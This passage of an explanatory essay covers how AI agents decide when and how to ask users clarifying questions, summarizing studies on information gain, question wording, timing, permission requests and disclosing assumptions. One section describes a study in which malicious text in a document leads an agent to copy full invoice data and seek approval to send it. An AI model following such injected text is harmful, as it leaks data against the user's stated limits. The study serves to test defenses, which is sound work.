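All of these calculations depend on numbers that somebody has to choose and nobody can observe, such as a utility of 0.3 for a missed room. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that the downsides of different actions may not even be measurable on a single scale, since a long-winded answer wastes time while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible.

The agent doesn't need exact numbers, however, if every plausible set of them leads to the same choice. With p at 71 percent and the other utilities as in the first table, Ana's agent should ask as long as the utility of an unwanted booking is below about 0.33, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether it is 0 or 0.2. If the plausible range includes 0.33, this utility is the one number worth discussing with Ana.

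Researchers can also measure some of the burden that questions place on users. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations, matched for the number of questions the agent asked. A language model had rated how worthwhile each question was, marking it down if the user had already given the answer or the agent could have looked it up. In 74 percent of the comparisons where the annotators had a preference, they found the conversation with the less worthwhile questions more tiring. Question length predicted their choice only 57 percent of the time. The fixed penalty per question that Dong and colleagues use therefore misses much of what bothers people.

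Leaving the estimates to the model has had mixed results. The agent that Dong and colleagues built matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and penalty per question. It also responded to the stakes, asking more questions before diagnosing a disease, where a correct answer earned 10 points, than before guessing an animal, where one earned 1 point. But the researchers supplied the rewards, the penalty for each question and lists of possible actions and questions, which an agent working for Ana would not have. The agent also asked too many questions when the penalty was very high. In one test, it scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, when it would have scored 0 by asking nothing.

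Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptation of this method with eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks. It took up slightly more of the user's attention than letting the models ask freely, and earned slightly less reward. Their version compared a question's information gain with a threshold, so it could favor questions whose answers would change nothing. Better estimates of a question's value might still help. A fixed limit of one to three questions per task worked more reliably, cutting the demand on the user's attention by 36 to 73 percent while keeping 86 to 94 percent of the reward. However, much of that reward came from work that needed no questions, and the limits kept only 49 to 80 percent of the reward that asking had added.

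A designer can combine the two methods by ranking questions by their estimated value and setting a fixed limit on how many the agent can ask, in case the estimates are poor. The limit should not apply to requests for permission, which the agent has to make no matter how many questions it has already asked.

### Possibilities nobody listed

In Horvitz's model, the user either wants the action or does not. But Ana might want both contractors for the second day only, or on a video call. As with the earlier estimate of what she wants, the agent can't list every possibility.

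Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this calculation possible by sampling. In their test on factual questions, a language model proposes five things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. But sampling can miss a gap in the plan. If all five guesses assume eight guests, the agent will predict that Ana's answer about the guest list would change nothing, and will give the question a value of zero. Repeated drafts fail because of the same confident error, and here the careful calculation makes the error look better founded than it is.

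The agent can reduce the problem by grouping possibilities that call for the same action. For the hotel booking, it can group the arrangements Ana might have in mind by how many rooms she needs each night. The agent can then check whether a number it has not considered would change the booking, without imagining the reason for it. It can also reserve some probability for a possibility it has missed. This makes irreversible actions less attractive and gives the agent some reason to ask an open question such as "Who is coming?", since the answer may be one it did not think of.

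### Gaps that depend on one another

Calculating the value of one question at a time can also go wrong even when the agent has thought of every possibility. Suppose the meeting room seats ten. Ana's team of eight would fit with the two contractors, or with a director who may drop in, but not with all three guests. A larger room is expensive, so the agent would book it only if it were sure that eleven people were coming. An answer about only the contractors or only the director would not change the booking, so each question has a value of zero by itself and the agent asks neither, although the two answers together could show that it needs the larger room. The 25-minute limit in the ride-planning task is similar because it matters only in combination with other facts.

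Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, studied this problem for sensors and medical tests, where each observation has a cost. They point out that the usual method, picking the most valuable observation at each step, is not guaranteed in general to come close to the best selection. They found efficient methods for variables linked in a single chain, such as one sensor's readings over time. For networks only slightly more complicated, they proved that finding the best set of observations belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe to be much harder than NP-complete ones. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list as a limitation.

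An agent with five open matters can avoid the full difficulty by checking all ten pairs. For each pair, it drafts the plan with both answers changed and checks whether this changes anything it is about to do. It should also count everything that depends on each answer. Whether the contractors come affects the meeting room as well as the hotel bill. If Ana says they are not coming, the question about the director no longer matters, because nine people fit in the room.

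## Choosing, wording and timing the question

Even when an agent is right to ask, a vague question may not get the information it needs. If Ana's agent writes "Could you give me more details about the trip?", she may reply that it is a two-day team meeting in Lisbon, which the agent already knew. Much of the early research on clarification questions was about online forums and search engines, where people leave out information as they do when they delegate a task. More recently, researchers have trained models to ask better questions.

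### Ranking questions by their likely answers

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, give the example of someone who asks a forum for help with the Ubuntu operating system but leaves out some details. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good response, because the person can probably answer it and the answer will help. Asking for the make of their wifi card wouldn't help, because it has nothing to do with the problem. Asking whether they run one specific build of Ubuntu is too narrow, because a "no" rules out almost nothing.

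Rao and Daumé turned this idea into a score for a question q about a post p:

score(q) = Σ P(a | p, q) × U(p + a)

Here a is a possible answer, and U measures how useful the post would be with that answer added. This is similar to the value of information, but it uses the completeness of a post instead of the quality of a decision. The researchers trained their model on 77,097 forum posts, each with a question and its answer. For a new post, the model ranked the questions people had asked about the ten most similar posts.

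Ten experts then judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, with two experts per post. The two agreed little on which question was best, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.87 when the researchers also counted cases where one expert's best question was acceptable to the other. There are often several good questions, so an agent doesn't need to find the single best one.

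*Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019) introduced Qulac, a collection of over 10,000 questions and answers for testing search systems. As *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) explains, crowd workers wrote questions about broad or ambiguous search topics, and workers then answered them as if they were interested in one aspect of the topic. A single answer to the best question for each search raised the accuracy of the top result by more than 150 percent. This is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each question knowing how well it would work. ClariQ, the subject of *ConvAI3* (2020), extended Qulac with unambiguous topics, so researchers could also check whether a system asked needless questions.

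### Which questions people answer

*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) studied a feature of the search engine Bing that displayed a question and up to five clickable answers above the search results. In data from 74.6 million displays, questions that suit almost any search, such as "What would you like to know about…?", were common but drew relatively few clicks. People clicked far more often on questions that suit only certain searches, such as "Who are you shopping for?". Click rates differed by as much as 500 percent between question templates. The number of answers hardly mattered, although questions with only two did slightly worse. Clicks show that people were willing to answer, but not that their answers improved the results.

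*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) measured how many questions people would tolerate. Paid participants read about a product and then helped a program find it by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". They answered an average of 11.4 questions per product when the program corrected wrong answers before using them, and 21 when it used the answers as given. The share of people who stopped because they were tired was 14 percent with the corrections and 34 percent without them. Each answer took about seven seconds, but a busy user would probably have less patience than someone paid to find a product.

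Between 12 and 17 percent of the answers contradicted the product's description, and people got a few questions wrong almost every time. An agent that receives an unexpected answer should therefore consider whether its question was unclear.

Asking a poor question can be worse than asking nothing. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web, with one search about Bellevue, Washington. For that search, a low-quality question was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. A mid-quality question was whether they needed information about Bellevue, Nebraska. The high-quality question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five options, including the right one.

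Low-quality questions reduced both search performance and satisfaction, though a good question afterward partly made up for this. People did better and took less time when the system showed only its high-quality questions than when it always showed a question. In a separate experiment, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that mid-quality questions were harmful too. If Ana's agent can think only of a mediocre question, it may do better to keep working until it has a more precise one.

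### How information gain scores a question

Information gain, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty, is one way to measure how precise a question is. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 0 when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

gain = H now − Σ P(answer) × H after that answer

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose Ana's colleagues are all free on four pairs of days: Tuesday and Wednesday or Thursday and Friday, in either of her two free weeks. The agent assumes that she has one pair in mind and that all four are equally likely, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. It considers two questions.

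The first question is "Do you want Tuesday and Wednesday of the first week?" There is a one in four chance that she will say yes, leaving no uncertainty. If she says no, three pairs remain, with an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The average uncertainty after her answer is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

The second question is "Do you want the first week or the second?" Either answer leaves two equally likely pairs, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The gain is 1 bit, so this question is better.

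The order changes if the agent has a good guess. Suppose the agent infers from Ana's messages that there is a 70 percent chance she wants Tuesday and Wednesday of the first week, and a 10 percent chance for each of the other pairs.

| What the agent believes | Gain from asking about one pair | Gain from asking about the week |
|---|---|---|
| All four pairs are equally likely | 0.81 bits | 1.00 bit |
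| One pair has a probability of 70 percent | 0.88 bits | 0.72 bits |

An agent should therefore ask the user to confirm a strong guess. If it has none, it should ask a question that splits the possibilities evenly. In either case, if the agent can show Ana all four pairs and let her pick one, a single reply removes all the uncertainty.

Mistaken answers reduce the gain. If people answered the question about the week wrongly 15 percent of the time, in line with Zou, Kanoulas and Liu's results, its gain in the first case would fall from 1 bit to 0.39. A clearly worded question can therefore be more useful than a cleverly chosen one. If Ana would be happy with any of the dates, though, the information has no value.

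### Training models to ask

The gain is hard to calculate for a real request because nobody can list every goal a user might have. During training, however, the researchers know the user's goal and can measure how much an exchange raises the probability a model assigns to it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes training a small model called a clarifier. The clarifier follows a customer-service agent and decides after each tool call whether to put a question to the user. Its reward for a question is:

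reward = [log P(goal | history, question, reply) − log P(goal | history)] ÷ length of the goal

The clarifier earned a reward of 0 if it asked nothing. A question could earn a negative reward if the exchange distracted the model and made the true goal seem less likely. The simulated user gave information only in response to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the clarifier could have earned rewards by asking vague ones.

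The researchers trained the clarifier on retail tasks and tested it with five agents on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table compares it with a larger model without this training.

| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 0 |
| Larger, without this training | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| Smaller, trained on information gain | 27.3% | 1.2 |

The trained clarifier added only 0.3 steps to the average task, because better information saved the agents some work. The evidence for the improvement is modest, since most of the gain came from the 50 airline tasks, and the gain on the retail tasks was 1.4 points. The low completion rates are mainly due to the agents, since one of them completed only 18 percent of the tasks even when it had the user's full intent from the start. The same agent completed 15.4 percent without a clarifier and 17.8 percent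 with the trained one.

The researchers also trained a version of the clarifier with a language model judging the quality of each question. The same agent completed 13.2 percent of the tasks with that clarifier, fewer than with no clarifier. Designers should therefore be wary of judging questions by how good they look.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a single model both to ask and to answer. Their method, CIGAsk, uses one reward for the content of a question and another for the decision to ask it. The first compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

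gain = log P(correct answer | question and reply) − log P(correct answer | question only)

A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities, so the standard stays the same as the model learns. When the model being trained calculated them instead, it asked fewer of the questions it should have asked and gave worse answers.

The second reward is positive or negative, depending on whether the request was ambiguous:

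| Request | The model asks | The model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

In one example, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward" from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for more context, the user repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong amount. The CIGAsk model asked, "Which period are you asking about?" The user replied that it was 2019, and the model answered correctly.

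Li and colleagues tested the larger of their two models on 1,952 questions about financial documents, removing each reward in turn. The answer score measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one, with a maximum of 1.

| Rewards in training, besides one for correct answers | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
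| Content of the question only | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Decision to ask only | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

Without the reward for the decision, the model rarely asked, and its questions failed about twice as often. Sometimes it wrote a question and then made up the user's answer. Without the reward for content, it still asked often, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

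An agent trained this way could still annoy its users by asking unnecessary questions. Only 16 percent of the requests in this collection were ambiguous, and at that rate about three in five of the requests the model asked about would be clear. Both methods also relied on cooperative simulated users and on tasks with a known goal or answer. To train an agent on requests like Ana's, a company would first have to find out what each user had wanted.

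### Open questions, choices, defaults and batches

The same gap can lead to questions of several forms. The table compares four of them, using Ana's trip.

| Form | Example | Suits a case where | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Who is coming to Lisbon?" | The agent cannot list the likely answers | It takes more effort to answer, and the reply may be vague |
| Multiple choice | "Should the two contractors come for both days, for one day or not at all?" | There are a few distinct answers | The right answer may not be on the list |
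| Proposed default | "I plan to book for the eight people on your team calendar. Should I change that?" | One answer is much more likely than the rest | The user may accept it without thinking |
| Batch | The guest list, the dates and a limit on deposits in one message | Several questions do not depend on one another | One hard question may delay the answers to the others |

The search studies support asking specific questions and offering lists that cover the likely answers, but none of them compared all four forms. Adding "something else" to a multiple-choice question makes it safer, because Ana can then say that only one contractor is coming. Stating what each option involves also helps her decide, as in "Including the contractors adds two rooms, about €600 in total."

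A proposed default is quick to answer and, as the calculation about dates showed, is the most informative yes-or-no question when the agent has a strong guess. It also lets Ana catch the agent's confident mistake of booking for eight, if she reads the number. The agent should wait for her reply if it cannot undo the step, and it should never treat silence as permission.

Batching questions reduces interruptions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which models several tasks competing for one person's attention, counts the interruption from a notification separately from the time spent answering. Suppose each interruption is as bad for Ana as losing three minutes, and each answer takes her one minute. Three separate questions then use up the equivalent of twelve minutes, while one message with all three uses up six. The agent should leave out any question that another answer might make unnecessary.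 For example, it should find out whether the contractors are coming before asking whether they need separate rooms.

Even a well-chosen question can make the user less careful afterward. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with help from an AI assistant. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Every participant received one correct recommendation and two that each broke a stated requirement. In one case, the assistant recommended a lock that the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive when they needed it within one.

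People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They accepted 52 percent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 percent for the other group. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because their recommendations suited their tastes better. But they pointed out only 23 percent of the faults in parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 37 percent of the faults in other parts. Being asked about something seems to have made people assume that the assistant had got it right.

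After Ana answers the question about the contractors, her agent should therefore show her both the preference she expressed and the requirements it has checked. It could write, "Ten rooms, as you asked, at €20 a night over the policy limit," so that she is unlikely to miss the problem.

### Asking for permission

A request for permission has a different purpose, because the agent has already chosen an action and the user has to judge whether to allow it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that a next step that looks harmless may complete something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Malicious text in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the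 auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests. Each made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the requests were unsafe. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
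|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's original limit and shows the exact action. It then shows the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and links to the evidence for it.

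Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Comparing the last two rows isolates the benefit of organizing those facts, which is uncertain. After adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design. Unsafe requests would also be much rarer in ordinary use, where people may get used to approving everything.

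The ledger depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test of 120 violations, this software detected 107, reported that it lacked the evidence to judge six, and missed seven, which a reviewer would get no warning about. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing missing evidence as missing, so that people do not mistake a gap in the record for a sign of safety.

The agent has held the dates only provisionally, but paying Ana's non-refundable deposit would also in effect fix them. If the agent asks only "May I pay the hotel €400?", Ana may not realize this. A better request would be: "The hotel wants a €400 deposit by five o'clock and will not refund it. Three of your colleagues have not confirmed the dates. If the dates change, you will lose the money. May I pay it?" The agent should attach the hotel's terms and the replies it has received so far.

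### Asking at the start or when the gap appears

Asking early can prevent wasted work, but the agent might soon have found the answer itself. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They removed information from 84 task versions and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the expected number of steps, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

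| Task and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Software repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Software repair, input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Software repair, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

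In the tool-use tasks, which took only 6 to 20 steps, learning the goal helped greatly at the start and hardly at all by the middle. In software repair, late answers were less useful than early ones but still much better than none. The software results contradict Gulati and colleagues' statement in their summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than never asking. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. A third set of tasks, based on office work, was too difficult for the models, so it showed no clear effect of timing.

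Agents often ask later than they should. When three models were free to ask their own questions on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are about a year old. The design described earlier, which uses a separate agent to detect gaps, asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages.

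The best time for an agent to ask a question may be a bad time to interrupt the user. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes experiments by Iqbal and Bailey, who found that holding notifications until a natural break in a person's work could reduce frustration and speed up reactions. The best break depended partly on how relevant the notification was to the person's task.

Waiting for a break delays the task, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* includes this delay in its model. The agent tries to minimize the sum of the penalties for the time each task remains unfinished (weighted by its urgency), the searches, the interruptions and the time spent answering. Suppose an hour's delay adds 2 units, and an interruption adds 5 while Ana is presenting to a client but 1 during a break. If her next break is in an hour, waiting adds 3 units and asking now adds 5, so the agent should wait.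 If the break is three hours away, waiting adds 7, so it should ask now. The agent can also keep searching while it waits, and if it finds the answer before the break, it can drop the question.

The best time to ask Ana questions is just after she sends the request at two o'clock, while she is still thinking about the trip. The agent should spend a minute or two checking her calendar, the travel policy and her recent messages, and then ask about the contractors, because the headcount affects almost everything that follows. The same message can propose dates and ask for advance permission to pay deposits. If she would rather approve each deposit individually, the agent will have to ask again when it finds a hotel, and the five o'clock deadline may justify interrupting her.

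## Working on stated assumptions while the user is away

Suppose Ana's agent sends its questions at five past two and gets no reply because she is in meetings until six. If it stops work, she loses the afternoon. If it picks its own answers without telling her, she may not find out until the bill arrives. It can avoid both problems by continuing the task on provisional assumptions that it tells her about and that she can still change.

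### Five steps for using an assumption

1. Record the assumption before acting on it, with the evidence for it, the steps that depend on it, how to undo them and the latest time to do so.
2. Start with work that would turn out the same whatever the user's answer.
3. When dependent work can't wait, choose the option that is easiest to undo, even if the user more probably wants another one.
4. Tell the user what the agent assumed, what it did as a result and what it left alone.
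5. When an answer arrives, use the record to find every step that depended on the assumption, and redo only those.

The order of work matters because Ana could answer at any time. The earlier estimate gave a 71 percent chance that she wants the contractors in Lisbon, so work that relies on their coming has a 29 percent chance of being wasted. Comparing hotels that could take either group does not have that risk.

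The agent has to judge each action separately, because actions based on the same assumption can differ in how easy they are to undo. If it assumes that the contractors are coming, it can hold two extra rooms and release them tomorrow at no charge. But if it emails them an invitation, it can't undo that once they have read it.

An assumption can't replace missing permission, so the agent still may not pay the deposit.

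### Ana's afternoon

The times and prices in this example are invented.

| Time | What the agent does | What Ana can still change at six |
|---|---|---|
| 2:05 | Sends its questions and records two assumptions: ten guests, and Tuesday and Wednesday of the first free week | Both assumptions |
| 2:10 | Reads the travel policy and compares hotels with at least ten free rooms | Everything |
| 3:00 | Holds ten rooms, with free cancellation until noon the next day | The hotel, the dates and the number of rooms |
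| 3:15 | Asks the team to keep the two days free but not to buy flights yet | The dates, by sending another email |
| 4:00 | Drafts an agenda and two budgets, one for eight people and one for ten | All three drafts |
| 5:00 | Lets a cheaper hotel's deadline for the €400 deposit pass | Nothing, if that hotel has filled up |

At ten to six the agent sends its report: "I assumed that both contractors are coming, because you asked them last week if they were free in March. I held ten rooms, and you can cancel two for free until noon tomorrow. I have not written to the contractors. A cheaper hotel would have saved about €300, but it required a €400 deposit, which I did not pay."

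Ana answers that the contractors are staying behind to cover for the team. The agent finds the entry in its record, releases two rooms, discards the budget for ten and checks whether a smaller meeting room would do. The dates, hotel and agenda stay the same. The agent's report also satisfies Bratman's condition that shared plans be out in the open.

The refundable rooms kept her options open but cost €15 a night more than the cheaper hotel's, or €300 for ten rooms over two nights. Waiting also wasn't fully reversible, because the cheaper hotel may now be full.

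### When an assumption stops being provisional

An assumption can become expensive to change once other people act on it. If a colleague ignores the agent's request and buys a cheap flight, moving the meeting will cost the price of that ticket, even though Ana can still cancel the rooms for free. The agent should be careful about whom it tells and make clear that the dates are not final.

Deadlines have a similar effect. Free cancellation ends at noon the next day, and if Ana hasn't answered by then, the agent commits her money by doing nothing. The assumption therefore needs an expiry time, like the commitments in joint-intention theory. For example, the agent could warn her again at 10:00 and release the rooms at 11:45 unless she has asked to keep them.

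The risk of error also grows with each assumption a step depends on. Suppose the agent is 71 percent sure about the contractors, 80 percent sure about the dates and 90 percent sure that the director isn't coming. If these are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.71 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 51 percent. A seating plan based on all three is about as likely to be wrong as right, although each assumption looked reasonable. A designer can limit how many unconfirmed assumptions any one step may depend on. Where drafts are quick to produce, the agent can prepare one for each possible answer, as it did with the budgets.

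The procedure also fails if Ana doesn't read the report. She might glance at the first line, reply "Great, thanks" and never notice the number of rooms. The agent should start with the assumptions that are uncertain and would cause serious problems if wrong, and should not treat a general thank-you as confirmation of everything below them. If it lists forty assumptions, including the color of the name badges, she will probably miss the one about the contractors.

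### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec supports parts of this procedure. The October 2025 version distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from making mistakes while carrying out the right one (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid pursuing the wrong goal, a model should identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. To limit the damage from mistakes, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a guideline from an earlier version that combines the two responses to a gap: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

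In its 2026 explanation of the Spec, OpenAI treats underspecified instructions as part of the chain of command, its framework for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. This makes sense because an agent's guess about how to fill a gap should never override a limit that Ana or her company has set.

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to ask when an ambiguity is genuine. Askell and colleagues describe the document as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, but they warn that Claude's behavior might not always reflect it and that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Designers therefore still have to test what a model does when it finds a gap in a user's plan.

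Under OpenAI's rule, the agent considers whether an action would be wrong if it had misread the user, while under Anthropic's it considers whether the request leaves real doubt. If Ana is available, the agent should ask her about the contractors under either rule. While she is away, OpenAI's test also helps the agent order its work, since booking rooms depends on the guest list and comparing hotels doesn't. However, the words "as appropriate" and "genuine" in these rules leave the model to judge when to ask.

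### How often Claude Code stops and how often users interrupt it

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study measured how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification and how often users interrupted it. Users with about ten sessions' experience interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts. Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

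The most common reasons for Claude's stops were:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Claude might avoid some of the stops in the largest group by working on provisional assumptions. It could try one approach and report the others, provided that switching later would be easy. Provisional assumptions could not replace the 23 percent of stops that concerned access or approval.

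Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions). New users let Claude run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Because experienced users also interrupted more, Anthropic concludes that many had moved from approving every step to watching and intervening. Ana can't watch and intervene from a meeting, so her agent has to leave her something she can correct afterward.

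On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible. This suggests that an agent can usually proceed on a provisional assumption. But Anthropic had Claude classify each action separately, which can miss later consequences. Holding a hotel room would look reversible, even though the hold can become a charge at noon the next day. Most of the Claude Code data also comes from programming, where work is easier to test and undo than in many other fields. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

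### Choices that users discover by accident

When an agent doesn't report its choices, even expert users can miss them. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used agents for tasks lasting from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another lost a whole experiment to a single wrong condition in the code, and caught the error only because an expert found the result suspicious.

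Checking the work against the plan didn't catch every error. One participant confirmed that the agent had followed the plan and later found a mistake in how it had carried out a step.

All the participants said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and useful, and less when they couldn't. One became less willing to hand over long tasks after hidden decisions caused problems. Another, whose agent sometimes listed options and gave its reasons, followed its top recommendation 80 percent of the time. Disclosing decisions need not slow such a user down much, though the interviews don't show how often those recommendations were right.

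Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, a workspace that displays an agent's run as a tree with the research goal at its root. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, which it deferred, and which it ruled out and why. In a test, 14 researchers reviewed one completed run in Atlas and another in an ordinary workspace with a chat and files. They reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the review much less work.

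Ana's agent could use the same three categories to report that it has pursued the refundable hotel, deferred the invitation to the contractors and ruled out the hotels that exceed the travel policy. She would then know which choices still needed her attention.

### What changes when people see the alternatives

A report can also show what would have happened under a different assumption. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds the correct price for state residents, but some of the children live elsewhere, so the teacher faces a surcharge at the door. Checking the price against the website wouldn't have helped, because it was accurate for state residents.

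The researchers tested whether seeing alternatives makes people rely less on a single answer. They gave 48 people two questions about data, such as whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys are more likely to win fights. Each question had several defensible analyses with very different results. Participants saw a single analysis for one question, with the most extreme result in one direction, and three or nine analyses side by side for the other. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses.

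The main measure was the weight that people gave to a displayed result:

weight = (final belief − initial belief) ÷ (displayed result − initial belief)

A weight of 0 means ignoring a result, and 1 means adopting it completely. Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 20 and ends at 14 has given that result a weight of 0.4. Showing several analyses reduced the weight on extreme results by about 0.28, and participants' final beliefs were closer to the median analysis.

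People also spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing the results. On scales from 1 to 9, they rated the task 0.67 points more complex and its presentation 0.41 points more demanding. Their productive mental effort may have risen slightly, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell. About two-thirds preferred seeing several analyses.

Participants rarely thought of alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the analysis, and ten gave a general answer such as trying a different model. A user who receives a finished plan may therefore need the agent to point out the choices in it. If Ana saw only a booking for ten people, she might check the price and dates without asking why it was for ten.

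The size of the benefit probably depends on the test's design. The single analysis was always an extreme one, so it could mislead people the most. Human experts also prepared the alternatives, and an agent might produce worse ones or miss the one that matters. The comparison between three and nine analyses was inconclusive, so the study doesn't show how many an agent should present. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) wanted an overview with details they could open. This format would let Ana see a few consequential choices first.

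*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a side chat that shows users an agent's choices while the agent is still working. Sidecar reads the agent's output and lists decisions the user's prompt left open. If someone asks for an app to organize a shared meal, for example, Sidecar can show that the agent has chosen a formula for the number of dishes. It also suggests ideas to explore, but it can't change the agent's work.

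Sixteen people tried Sidecar on one of two short tasks, making videos or building web tools. They gave a median rating of 6 out of 7 for considering alternatives they would not have thought of, compared with 4 without Sidecar. Six people noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, in time to redirect it. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 with Sidecar.

Some of that effort went into suggestions that people didn't need. A designer without a coding background saw notes about an algorithm that she had deliberately left to the agent. Others found it tiring when suggestions were too far ahead of what they were doing. Participants opened 45 of the 112 decisions and ideas that Sidecar listed. The test can't separate the effect of listing decisions from that of the chat, and five people mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. Participants were also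 at their screens during waits that typically lasted little more than a minute, so the results are weaker evidence about someone who returns after four hours.

Atlas reduced reported workload while the other two designs increased it, perhaps because the studies used different baselines. Without Atlas, users had to reconstruct the agent's choices from a long transcript. In the other two studies, people without the extra information could accept one result or wait for the agent to finish. Disclosure may therefore save effort for users who already check an agent's work and add effort for those who don't.

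### What a log of the agent's searches can miss

A complete log of an agent's searches may still not show users the assumption that matters. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write research reports without further input. The researchers gave agents the same task for pairs of users who differed in one relevant respect, then compared the agents' searches and final recommendations. Other language models judged which user each search or recommendation suited. The main experiment covered 24 tasks, 110 pairs and models from five families.

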